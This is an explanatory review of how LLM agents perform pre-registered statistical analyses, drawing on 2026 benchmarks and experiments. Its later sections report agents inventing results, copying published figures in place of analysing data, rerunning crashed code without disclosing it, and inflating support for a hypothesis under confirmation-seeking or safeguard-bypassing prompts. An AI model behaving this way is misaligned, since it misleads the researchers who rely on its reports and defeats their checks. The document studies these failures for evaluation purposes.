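# Checking statistical analyses run by AI agents against a pre-registered plan

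## What a pre-registered analysis is and what makes a result valid

A pre-registered analysis is a statistical analysis for which someone made a time-stamped record of the hypothesis, data, test and decision rule before seeing the results. Medicine adopted the practice first. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of trials, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Psychology and related fields followed after a decade of failed replications. In one large project that repeated published psychology experiments, 97% of the originals had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. A public plan lets readers see which analytic choices the analysts made before seeing the data and which they made afterwards.

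LLM agents can now do statistical analyses that until recently only people could do. An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop, running code and reading the output before deciding its next step. Given a data file and a hypothesis, it can clean the data, choose and run a test, and write up a conclusion without human supervision. Whether to believe that conclusion depends on statistical ideas that are much older than agents.

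### The p-value and its condition

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, usually the claim that there is no effect or difference, such as that two groups have the same mean. The analyst computes a summary of the data, such as the difference between the group means, and then the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null were true. The American Statistical Association's definition, which Etz quotes in *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?*, says this probability is calculated under "a specified statistical model". That model includes the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions, such as that the rows of the dataset are independent. If the p-value is at or below a threshold α, most often 0.05, the analyst rejects the null.

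A p-value is valid if it meets one condition, which *Valid p-Values and Expectations of p-Values Revisited* (2020) writes as

Pr(p ≤ α, when the null is true) ≤ α.

If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a p-value at or below a threshold α is at most α. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) requires this for every α between 0 and 1, so that small p-values occur no more often than small numbers would in a uniform random draw. A thousand valid tests of nonexistent effects, at a threshold of 0.05, should produce at most about fifty false positives.

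The condition describes how a procedure behaves across many possible datasets, so nobody can tell whether a lone p = 0.03 is valid without knowing how the analyst arrived at it. Even a valid p-value measures neither the probability that the hypothesis is true nor the size or importance of an effect, according to the Association's principles, which are listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016).

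The estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis aims to estimate, and it defines how the size of an effect is measured. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave LLM agents a dataset on soccer referees and fixed the estimand as the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. If they had left it open, one agent could have reported an odds ratio and another a difference in risk, and the results would have seemed to disagree when they measured different things. Even with a fixed estimand, competent analysts can choose different specifications. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices, covering the sample, variables, model, test and standard errors. For example, when 29 human teams tested the referee hypothesis with differing specifications, 20 found significant bias.

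### Choices made after seeing the data

An analyst computes a test statistic T from data y under a specification φ. If the analyst settles φ beforehand and computes T(y; φ), the validity condition can hold. Computing T under several specifications and reporting the best result breaks the condition. This is called specification search, or p-hacking when the aim is a small p-value.

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a less obvious problem. An analyst runs a single test in good faith, but chooses it after looking at the data and would have chosen another test had the data come out differently. The statistic is then T(y; φ(y)), where the specification φ(y) is a function of the data y.

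Their example is a study testing the hypothesis that context affects how Democrats and Republicans do on a short mathematics test, with problems about either health care or the military. An effect found only among men would fit the hypothesis, since men might be more ideological, and so would an effect found only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The analyst also has to decide where to cut the seven-point party scale and whether to keep the independents. Each choice looks reasonable given the data that prompted it. But the false-alarm rate depends on what the analyst would have done with all the datasets that might have turned up, and in a great many of them this analyst would have found a reasonable way to reach significance. Just choosing to test whichever of two independent subgroups shows the stronger difference raises the false-alarm rate from a nominal 5% to nearly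 10%.

Researchers often object that they ran only one analysis and that it is unfair to criticize them for tests they never ran. Gelman and Loken grant that their argument is "somewhat paradoxical", but reply that a p-value is already a statement about data that did not occur, so anyone who uses one has accepted this kind of reasoning. They add that forking paths do the most damage when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy, and much less when a large effect appears in a large, clean sample. The argument does not depend on motive, so it is easy to apply to AI agents.

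### What a plan settles and what it leaves open

Pre-registration fixes the analysis choices φ before anyone has seen the data y, but it doesn't ensure that those choices are good. It also separates confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for hypotheses worth testing later.

An analysis can follow its pre-registered plan and still give a wrong result. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents used a cancer dataset to examine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with the tumour's purity. A handful of extreme points produce a highly significant slope in a linear regression, but a Spearman test, which uses only the rank order of the values, finds no significant association. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers, ran the linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. If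 a pre-registered plan had called for linear regression, an agent that followed it would have reported the same false discovery, and it would have served its reader better by switching to the rank test and saying so.

Even if the agent discloses that it switched tests because of outliers it had just seen, the specification depends on the data, and the reader doesn't know the error rate of the whole procedure. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, argues that once researchers may deviate, a registration no longer helps readers judge how severe a test the hypothesis faced. That is a good reason not to treat "pre-registered" as a guarantee of quality. It is a weaker reason to drop the practice, because without a plan the reader would not learn of the switch. A planner can also write the switch into the plan, with a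 rule to use the rank test if the outliers exceed a stated limit. The rule is then part of φ, and anyone can work out its false-alarm rate by simulation before the data arrive.

Three questions therefore need separate answers.

- **Soundness:** is the analysis statistically valid for these data and this estimand?
- **Adherence:** did the run follow the plan?
- **Truthful reporting:** does the report state what the agent actually did?

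In the tumour case, with linear regression as the planned method, an agent that follows the plan fails only on soundness, and one that openly switches methods fails only on adherence. An agent that runs the rank test but reports that it ran the planned regression fails on both adherence and truthful reporting, though its statistics may be sound. This is a silent deviation, a departure from the plan that the final report does not disclose. Bertran and colleagues saw worse combinations of failures in pilot runs. Some agents wrote confident reports of entirely invented results, and others recalled the published findings on soccer referees from their training data and never analysed the file.

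### How an agent run proceeds

Miao and colleagues gave their agent a scientific question, a dataset and a description of the data, and had it work in R, a statistical programming language. At each turn the agent produces an action, which may be code, an interim decision or the final answer. The software environment runs any code and returns an observation, such as a data summary, a warning, a fitted model or a p-value. The agent bases its next action on the whole history of actions and observations. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents a Python session, a command line and a file editor, and stopped each run at 250 messages or 60 minutes. The transcript is the full record of messages, code, tool calls and outputs.

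Most runs go through roughly the following stages, and a deviation can enter at nearly all of them.

1. *Loading.* The agent opens the file and prints its size and column types. It may open the wrong file or read only part of the right one. If loading fails, it may write code that generates stand-in data.
2. *Exploring.* It looks at distributions, missing values and correlations. Nothing has departed from the plan yet, but from here on every choice can depend on what the agent has seen.
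3. *Cleaning.* It drops rows, fills gaps, recodes variables. An exclusion rule that the plan never mentioned takes one line of code.
4. *Checking assumptions.* It tests, say, whether the residuals look normal. A failed check offers a respectable reason for test switching, which means running a different test or model from the planned one.
5. *Fitting.* It runs the model. It can also run six models and keep one, or retreat to a simpler one after an error message.
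6. *Reporting.* It writes the conclusion. Unless someone has built a check into the system, nothing forces the numbers in the text to match the numbers in the output, or the text to mention the five models that the agent dropped.

To produce training examples, Miao and colleagues had a stronger model follow a fixed workflow that chooses the method fourth, after a basic look at the data, a detailed look that includes correlations, and a round of assumption checks. This order is sensible for an agent with no plan, and it helps catch outliers. It is also a clear case of φ(y), because the analysis is chosen after seeing the data. Habits that improve the soundness of an agent's analysis will therefore reduce its adherence to the plan whenever the data suggest a different method.

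Low cost makes this worse. Vaccaro points out that recruiting human participants takes money and time, which limits how many configurations researchers try, whereas an extra configuration of an experiment on AI agents takes seconds and pennies, and the abandoned ones leave no trace in the published paper. Vaccaro is writing about agents as experimental subjects, but the point applies at least as strongly to agents as analysts, since refitting a model to data already in memory takes almost no time or money.

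### How often people depart from their plans

Human researchers are the natural baseline for agents, and they often depart from their plans without fully disclosing it. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017, which together had 38 plans. The team excluded 11 plans, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis. Of the 27 studies left, two followed their plans throughout and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 (89%) contained at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose. Undisclosed changes affected the statistical analysis in 13 studies, the exclusion criteria in 12 and the sample size in five. Some of these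 changes were surely harmless, but the coders did give studies the benefit of the doubt wherever the plan and article could be reconciled.

Clinical trials have stricter rules but did about as badly. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared the outcomes in each article with those in the protocol or registry. Fifty-eight trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. The articles contained 365 new outcomes that were not declared as new, more than five per trial; authors declared only 13.7% of their additions. In a reply that *COMPare* reproduces, one journal objected that pre-specified outcomes or methods "can be suboptimal or wrong". That is true, but it doesn't undermine the findings, because the team had counted every openly declared change as correct reporting.

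Newer work has found little improvement. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and again found frequent undisclosed deviations, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. Peter Clayson's team found that 15 of 92 published brain-wave (EEG) studies (16%) kept fully to their plans, as reported in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Clayson attributes this more to lack of time than to fraud. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues, 2025) found deviations in all 100 of the meta-analyses it sampled, with a median of nine deviations each, eight of them undisclosed.

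These percentages measure different things. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues checked 23 decisions per study and counted a deviation whenever the article reported a decision that the plan had left out. The median plan covered only 13 of the 23, so many of their deviations came from vagueness alone, and Claesen and colleagues would often not have counted these. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them clinical, and estimated that 29% to 37% had a changed primary outcome. That estimate covers only one item and combines disclosed and undisclosed changes, because many of the articles had not recorded the difference. A fair comparison between agents and people would have to use the same list of items and the same rule for vague plans. The best available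 human figure for the share of studies with at least one undisclosed deviation is about nine in ten, from small samples in psychology and medicine.

Evidence on whether pre-registration affects results is mixed. Vaccaro cites early evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results. But *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 comparable studies without pre-registration and found no clear difference in the share of significant results or in effect sizes, though the pre-registered studies had larger samples. The comparison is observational, so it cannot show that plans are useless, but it does suggest that an unenforced plan changes little.

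Reviewers and editors rarely enforce pre-registered plans. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a finding that, among 201 pre-registered articles in the PLOS journals, only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration in their reports. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of enforcement to reviewers already having too much to do and to the slow, careful reading needed to compare a plan with a paper. The COMPare team needed between one and seven hours per trial to check outcomes alone.

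## How often agents choose and run a valid analysis

In 2026 several research teams measured how well LLM agents do statistics when the request favours no particular result. Agents can often rerun an analysis that someone else has written, but they do much worse when they have to choose the analysis themselves. A detailed plan prevents some but not all of their errors.

### Choosing the test: P-Bench

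In August 2026, Miao and colleagues released P-Bench, a set of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks from economics, biology and medicine, together with their own model, Fisher-R1. In each task, the agent must choose a statistical method, then report the method, a p-value and whether it rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

The team built the tasks from statistical claims in economics papers, cancer-genomics papers and Vanderbilt University's biostatistics teaching materials. They reran each original analysis on a clean machine, discarded any claim they could not reproduce, and took the correct p-value from the run's log. Reviewers trained in statistics then checked every task. In one task, the agent must test whether therapy without cash support reduced depression after three weeks. The data come from a trial of telephone therapy for older people living alone in Tamil Nadu, India, which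 measured the same people up to three times, so the 3,009 rows are not independent. The reference analysis is a mixed-effects regression, which allows for repeated measurements of one person, and gives p = 0.876.

The team labelled 222 of the tasks hard. Some of these call for a method that must be specified carefully, such as Cox regression for survival times. In others, the team deliberately damaged the data, for example by adding extreme values.

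Each attempt gets two scores. The first, Raw, asks only whether the agent's decision matches the reference. The second, Strict, also requires the p-value to be close to the reference on the scale

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This turns a p-value into the number of standard errors from zero that would produce it in a two-sided test, so p = 0.05 becomes 1.96. The two z values must differ by less than 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.04, for instance, the agent passes with anything from about 0.011 up to 0.05.

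| Model (year of release) | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-3-32B (2025) | 82.8% | 46.1% | 58.4% | 27.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 48.1% | 26.3% | 37.4% | 18.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B (2024) | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B (2026) | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

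These are average success rates for a single attempt. Because there are only two possible decisions, an agent can get the Raw score by luck, so GPT-5.4's 58% on hard tasks is less impressive than it looks. Retrying helps only a little. At least one of GPT-5.4's three attempts passed the Strict test in 39% of hard tasks. Some models' results also vary a lot between attempts. GPT-OSS-120B made the right decision in 48% of single attempts at easy tasks, but at least one of three attempts was right in 86% of those tasks.

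A Strict failure does not prove that an analysis was invalid, because P-Bench measures agreement with one reference analysis rather than a false-positive rate over many datasets. An agent can fail by choosing a different but defensible method, or by giving an answer that differs from the reference in a way that has no practical importance. For example, the reference for a task about coma patients is p = 0.0001, and under the published rule an answer of 0.00001 would fail. The P-Bench scores are therefore best read as a lower bound on how often these models produce a reasonable analysis. Bertran and colleagues avoided reference answers by having an AI auditor screen each analysis for validity, but their results depend on the auditor's judgement.

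### A wrong test, step by step

In the tumour example, GPT-5.4 reported an effect that a better test did not support. Miao and colleagues also give an example, from the synthetic tasks they wrote to train Fisher-R1, in which the wrong test misses an effect. A company sends 200 web requests to two pools of servers and asks whether the pools have different distributions of response time. Most requests take about a tenth of a second, and a few take much longer.

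Welch's t-test and the Mann–Whitney test each take one line of code and run without errors, but only the Mann–Whitney test gives the reference answer, p = 0.018. Welch's t-test, the obvious choice for comparing two groups, divides the difference between the group means by its standard error. The few very slow requests inflate the standard error, which shrinks the ratio and gives p = 0.071, so an agent that ran this test would not reject the null hypothesis. The Mann–Whitney test first replaces all 200 times with their ranks, so the slowest request counts as number 200 however slow it was. On the z scale, the result is 1.80 for the t-test and 2.36 for the Mann–Whitney test, so the t-test fails both the Raw and the Strict criterion.

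Miao and colleagues call the t-test the naive method, which is a little harsh, because with 200 requests its false-positive rate would probably stay near 5%. But the test doesn't match the estimand, because it compares means and the company asked about distributions. A company that paid for total server time might well care about the mean. A plan that named the estimand would have made clear which kind of comparison was needed.

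### What training changed

Fisher-R1 started as Qwen-2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code. The team created 8,642 practice tasks by having a language model write programs that simulate a dataset, run a suitable test and store the answer. Fisher-R1 first learned from 3,851 worked analyses by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then made eight attempts at each practice task and earned more reward the closer its p-value came to the stored one. Training on the worked analyses alone lowered the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model's Strict score on easy tasks from 36% to 30%. Practice alone raised it from 36% to 44%, and the two together raised it to 66%.

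The team also read one run per task from the 7-billion-parameter model before and after training. Strict successes rose from 124 to 212 of the 425 tasks. Before training, the most common failure was operational, meaning the run broke down before it reached a usable answer. These failures fell from 185 to 36 after training, and failures from choosing the wrong method fell from 50 to 29.

The trained model still failed 213 tasks. In 78, it specified the statistical model or design wrongly, including the 29 tasks where it used the wrong method. In another 65, it mishandled damaged data. The team found no case in which the sample, statistical model and standard errors were right but a miscalculation made the p-value wrong.

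Most of the improvement seems to come from the trained model completing more runs. Leaving out the runs that broke down, the original model succeeded in 124 of 240 tasks (52%) and the trained model in 212 of 389 (54%). The extra tasks that the trained model completed may have been harder, so this comparison could hide some learning. The model certainly got better at particular tests, with successes on tasks that call for a Spearman correlation rising from 7 of 55 to 42 of 55. But even after training specifically for hypothesis testing, it got about half of its completed analyses wrong by the Strict standard.

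### False positives over many datasets

Simulation can measure how often an agent finds an effect when there is none, which P-Bench cannot do. Liu (2026) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, using some of the newest models tested as analysts. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and had to say whether its forecasting model would beat the historical average in later months.

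In 110 of the datasets, none of the predictors was related to returns. Claude Opus 5.5 still claimed that its model would win in 34% of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44% and the older, open Qwen3-32B in 35%. A conventional regression test, corrected for the number of predictors it tries, gave a false positive in 8%. Liu had set no significance level, so the agents broke no instruction, but a reader who assumed their claims were as strict as a test at the 5% level would be badly misled.

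The agents' leniency also helped them find real effects. When a weak predictor existed, Terra claimed success in 84% of datasets, compared with 56% for the conventional test. That advantage largely disappeared when Liu loosened the conventional test until it gave as many false positives as the agent, and none of the three commercial models was then clearly better than the test. Liu also added one sentence telling the agent to claim success only at the 5% level, after adjusting for every specification it had tried. False positives fell to between 0% and 3%, but detection of the real predictor also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 71% to 15% for Terra and from 59% to 6% for Sol. The models can therefore apply a strict threshold, but Sol and Terra applied it far more strictly than they needed to.

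Some of the false positives in such experiments come from specification search. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tested eleven models on 240 experiments each, after removing any treatment effect. Each model spent ten rounds looking for the best way to adjust the estimate, and saw the p-value after every try. Depending on the model, 9.6% to 12.5% of the final results were significant, when 5% should have been. In a second version, the model had to commit to each round's adjustment before seeing the next batch of data, and the rate fell to 5.4% to 7.9%. The rate rose again to 8.8% to 12.1% when the researchers reran the second version's adjustments on the complete data and reported the most significant result, so the protection came from committing to an analysis before seeing the data.

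Agents do not report an effect in every dataset they analyse. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex answer yes-or-no questions about 11 real datasets, 100 times each, and repeated this on copies with every column shuffled. On five datasets, the agent said yes consistently and clearly more often than on the shuffled copies. On another five, it leaned towards no. On the remaining one, it leaned towards yes, but its answers overlapped substantially with those for the shuffled copies. Single runs sometimes disagreed with the overall pattern, and the team saw the agent read too much into non-significant estimates and rely on whichever test was most favourable.

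### From raw data to a supplied plan

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a University College London study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, tested an agent with increasing amounts of guidance. It used a published dataset on 7,802 eyes with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The original investigators had released their data and code, so the team could compare the agent's results with the original ones.

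The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team ran between February and July 2026. They used three prompts:

- **Prompt A** supplied the data and asked for research questions.
- **Prompt B** supplied the aims and asked the agent to write a statistical analysis plan and carry it out.
- **Prompt C** supplied a finished plan, which the team had written from the methods section of the original paper, and asked the agent to carry it out.

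They tried each prompt three times in each of three versions of the Claude software (Chat, Code and Cowork), which makes 27 runs.

The early stages went well. Two graders gave the 18 research questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, but only 3.0 for novelty. All nine of the agent's plans named the right methods, Kaplan–Meier curves and Cox regression. The Kaplan–Meier estimates, which describe how long patients take to reach an outcome, were almost identical across the 17 runs that finished. The summaries nearly always reported the numbers the code produced.

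Most of the errors were in the code that turned the plan into results. Under prompt B, seven of the nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes for the main outcome instead of 5,978, mostly or entirely because the agent wrote a strict inequality where the reference used a non-strict one. This mistake occurred in all three Chat runs and all three Code runs, so repeating the analysis and checking that the answers agreed would not have revealed it. A good plan did not guarantee good code. One of the best plans excluded the number of injections from the Cox model, but the agent's script included it. Another detailed plan led to a script that crashed. The agent fixed the script and reported the new results without mentioning the rerun.

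The supplied plan fixed the first problem, analysing the wrong number of eyes, in seven of the eight prompt C runs that finished. The plan also told the agent to leave out the injection count and explained why, but all eight runs included it. In the reference analysis, reading five more letters on an eye chart at the start multiplied the rate of reaching good vision by 1.43. Four of the eight runs came within 1% of that figure, and the other four were 12% to 15% too low. The team suggests that language models copy what a plan describes more reliably than they follow its instructions to leave something out.

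One prompt C run had more serious errors. The agent switched from R to Python and split the follow-up time into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which made the model's predictions look much better than they were. It also reported that patients with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent called this backwards result paradoxical but still offered an explanation for it.

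As in the tumour case, following the supplied plan perfectly would not have made the analysis sound. The team tested the original investigators' Cox model and found that several variables violated its main assumption, that effects stay proportional over time. The model also did not account for some patients contributing two eyes. None of the agent's runs checked the assumption, but when the team asked for diagnostic checks in a later round, the agent ran them successfully in 17 of 18 runs.

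This small study covered one model on one clean dataset, with three runs per condition, so its percentages should not be generalized. The kinds of error it found are more informative than their frequency. Memory of the published paper does not explain the results, because the model could recall the published figure of 5,978 eyes when asked but reported the 5,794 that its code had produced.

### Running code and drawing a valid inference

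Agents do better when they only have to run existing code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. The agent gets the original data and code and has to reproduce a published result. Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right and GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 35.8%.

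The team included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. For the rest, it kept only results that came out the same all three times people ran the code, so the scores don't measure how much of social science is reproducible. Many of the packages still had missing software or file paths that worked only on the author's computer. Claude repaired all of these by itself, whereas Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks. Giving the agents the published paper raised their overall scores slightly but lowered their scores on the ten impossible tasks. Claude had correctly said that all ten were impossible, but its accuracy on them fell to 63.3% when it had the paper, because it tended to copy the published number, which amounts to fabricating a result.

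GPT-5.4's 30% on hard P-Bench tasks and Claude's 93% here come from different models and tasks, so the difference doesn't measure how much worse agents do when they have to choose a method. But there is good reason to expect them to do worse. Broken code produces an error message that the agent can read and act on, while comparing means instead of ranks, or treating two eyes of one patient as two patients, produces none. Whether a p-value is valid depends on facts that the program's output does not contain, such as how the data arose, which quantity the question is about and what the analyst would have done with different data. An agent can therefore become very good at getting code to run without becoming much better at inference.

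*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately, using tasks that ask for the size of a causal effect. Of 426 programs that ran without error, 66 (15.5%) failed to give the right answer, even though any estimate within 50% of the reference counted as right. With a 10% tolerance, 27.2% failed. When Claude Sonnet's code ran, it was right 98% of the time, compared with 22% for Kimi's. In an earlier trial, models from two different companies gave the same wrong estimate, 5.075 where the reference was 1.428, so agreement between models is not good evidence of correctness.

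In a second experiment, nine models had to commit to a design for each of 23 studies before seeing the data, then write code to carry it out on synthetic data. They recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's design with a reference design that also specified details such as units and sample rules, the success rate rose to 51.5%. Most of the remaining failures were programs that did not run, partly because the models had one attempt and only basic software. In the 66 cases where a model's code ran with both designs, the success rate rose from 35.9% to 98.5%.

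That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to give an agent a detailed plan, but it probably overstates the benefit. Claude agents wrote the reference designs, and Claude models gained the most from them. No other model gained on the two newest studies, which were the only ones for which the team fixed every detail in advance.

An agent can also run an invalid procedure under the name of a valid one. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had a team of agents test how well the conclusions of ten published papers held up under alternative specifications. One agent wrote an invalid procedure and labelled it a randomization test. Another wrote a placebo test, which should find no effect, but let the real effect leak into it. Both tests would have given believable numbers, but a different agent caught the errors by reading the code.

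### How agents compare with human teams

Most research questions have no known correct answer, so some researchers compare agents with people instead. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had GPT-5.2 estimate six yearly trends from 720 million trades in European stock-index futures, a task that 164 human teams had already done. The data were confidential, so the researchers gave the model only a description of them and ran the code it wrote. They did this 158 times.

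On simple questions the median estimates were close. For the trend in clients' share of trading volume, they were −3.7% a year for GPT-5.2 and −3.3% for the human teams. The medians were further apart on questions that required more choices, for example −0.2% and −1.1% for market efficiency. The two sets of estimates differed significantly on five of the six questions.

Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2's estimates generally vary less than people's, though this depends on the measure of variation. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was narrower for GPT-5.2 on five questions, but the range covering the middle half of the estimates was narrower on only three. GPT-5.2 also produced some extreme estimates. For the fraction of client trades that used market orders, a tenth of its runs gave growth of 120% a year or more, which is implausible for a fraction that cannot exceed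 100%.

The results differed mainly because GPT-5.2 kept making the same choices. It usually fitted a straight line to the raw values, while many human teams averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. It rarely removed outliers or the trades around the market's opening and closing. The paper uses "error" only to mean a departure from what people did, so these differences don't show that GPT-5.2 was wrong. Human practice is a poor guide to the correct answer, since one human team estimated a trend of about minus six million percent a year.

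Agents can vary their analyses as much as people do. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents analyzed a much-studied question about immigration and support for social policy. OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of methods as human analysts had, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many specifications. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones.

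The choice of model can matter as much as the choice between agents and people. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (March 2026), Gao and Xiao gave 100 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6 the same ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund. A nonstandard error is the variation in results that comes from analysts' choices rather than from sampling, which the standard error measures. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, the correlation between successive returns. All the Opus agents used the variance ratio instead. To measure the trend in the gap between buying and selling prices, 86% of Opus agents worked with logarithms, compared with 10% of Sonnet agents.

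Some of these preferences determined the answer. Gao and Xiao asked the agents whether the fund's daily trading volume had changed. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1% a year, and the 60 that counted shares found that it shrank by about 4.6% a year. Both findings were correct, because the fund's price had roughly doubled. Of the Opus agents, 80% chose dollars, while the Sonnet agents split evenly. When Gao and Xiao later repeated the test with 35 agents running GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, 34 counted shares. Claude agents that used the same measure agreed closely, and the middle half of their estimates fell within a quarter of a percentage point of each other. Specifying dollars or shares in the request would therefore have removed nearly all of the disagreement.

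## How the wording of a request changes what agents report

Most of the agents described so far got neutral requests, but people who commission an analysis often hope for a particular answer and may tell the agent what they believe or ask it to find support for a hypothesis. In 2026 several teams gave agents the same data and question but varied the wording of the request. Asking agents to support a hypothesis changed what most of them reported. Telling an agent what to believe had little effect in two experiments and a clear effect in a third, where the agent had to try a hundred specifications before choosing one.

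Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran one of the first tests, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (February 2026). The two coding agents, from Anthropic and OpenAI, analysed data from four studies with null or near-null results, under eight different prompts. There were 640 sessions, an average of ten for each combination of agent, study and prompt. Null results make inflation easy to spot, because a large effect probably comes from the agent's choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), a separate paper from the P-Bench one, summarizes this study together with Bertran and colleagues' experiment. It reports that neutral wording, or wording that favoured one direction, shifted the estimates only modestly, while explicit prompts that got round the agents' safeguards inflated them. An agent's good behaviour under one wording is therefore a poor guide to what it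 will do under another.

### Five ways to ask the same question

Bertran and colleagues used two datasets besides the one on soccer referees. One came from a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the hypothesis was that assistance makes tasks take longer. The other came from a long series of US election surveys, and the hypothesis was that declared ideology and policy positions are more closely linked among people who watch more television news. The team fixed the estimand for each dataset and ran 4,946 analyses with four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of the open model Qwen3.

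Each agent got one of five personas:

- **Standard:** an expert statistician who must be rigorous and transparent.
- **Negative:** the same statistician, who suspects that the hypothesis is false.
- **Positive:** the same statistician, who is already convinced that the hypothesis is true and wants the last piece of evidence for a manuscript.
- **Confirmation-seeking:** an analyst who must search widely for the strongest defensible support and present the most favourable specification as the main result.
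- **Strong confirmation-seeking:** an analyst who must maximize the support at any cost and keep the purpose of the exercise out of the report.

The team forbade invented data under all five personas. For all four models, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the Negative one. The gap was 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming trial. The personas' beliefs alone accounted for little of this gap. The Negative and Positive personas differed only modestly, and in the soccer and programming data their p-values were almost indistinguishable from the Standard persona's.

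Bertran and colleagues compare the Positive persona to a user who describes a hypothesis as plausible, and the confirmation-seeking personas to a user who asks for supporting evidence. The second comparison is weak because the confirmation-seeking prompt was a long list of instructions, including to use one-sided tests and skip any correction for multiple comparisons. The results show how far these agents will go under strong pressure, and a casual remark would probably have less effect. The design also can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of the looser statistical rules.

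### What an auditor removed and what it left

An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own instructions, then reviewed every run. It read the whole transcript, scored the analysis from 0 to 10 on each of 13 criteria, and gave an overall verdict. The criteria included whether the analysis targeted the right estimand, respected the study design and drew a disciplined conclusion. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed.

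| Model | Negative | Standard | Positive | Confirmation-seeking | Strong confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The auditor rejected just over a fifth of runs under each of the first three personas and more than half under the two that sought confirmation. In its written reasons, it cited specification search and overclaimed conclusions far more often for the confirmation-seeking runs. Excluding the rejected runs moved the confirmation-seeking results closer to the others, most clearly in the programming trial.

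A gap remained after the audit, because an agent can search for a favourable result and still produce an analysis that looks defensible at every step. The runs that passed also still had a great deal of ordinary disagreement. On the television question, they disagreed even on whether the effect was positive or negative. They used different control variables, regression methods, standard errors and ways of combining survey years. Most of those choices were not errors, so an audit for errors would not remove them.

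The way the runs were audited may have affected the rejection rates. Sonnet was both the auditor and one of the analysts, and its own analyses had the lowest overall failure rate (18%). It may have done better work, or it may have judged work like its own more leniently. The auditor also read the whole conversation, so it may have rejected some runs partly because of the request they received. An auditor that saw only the analysis might reject fewer.

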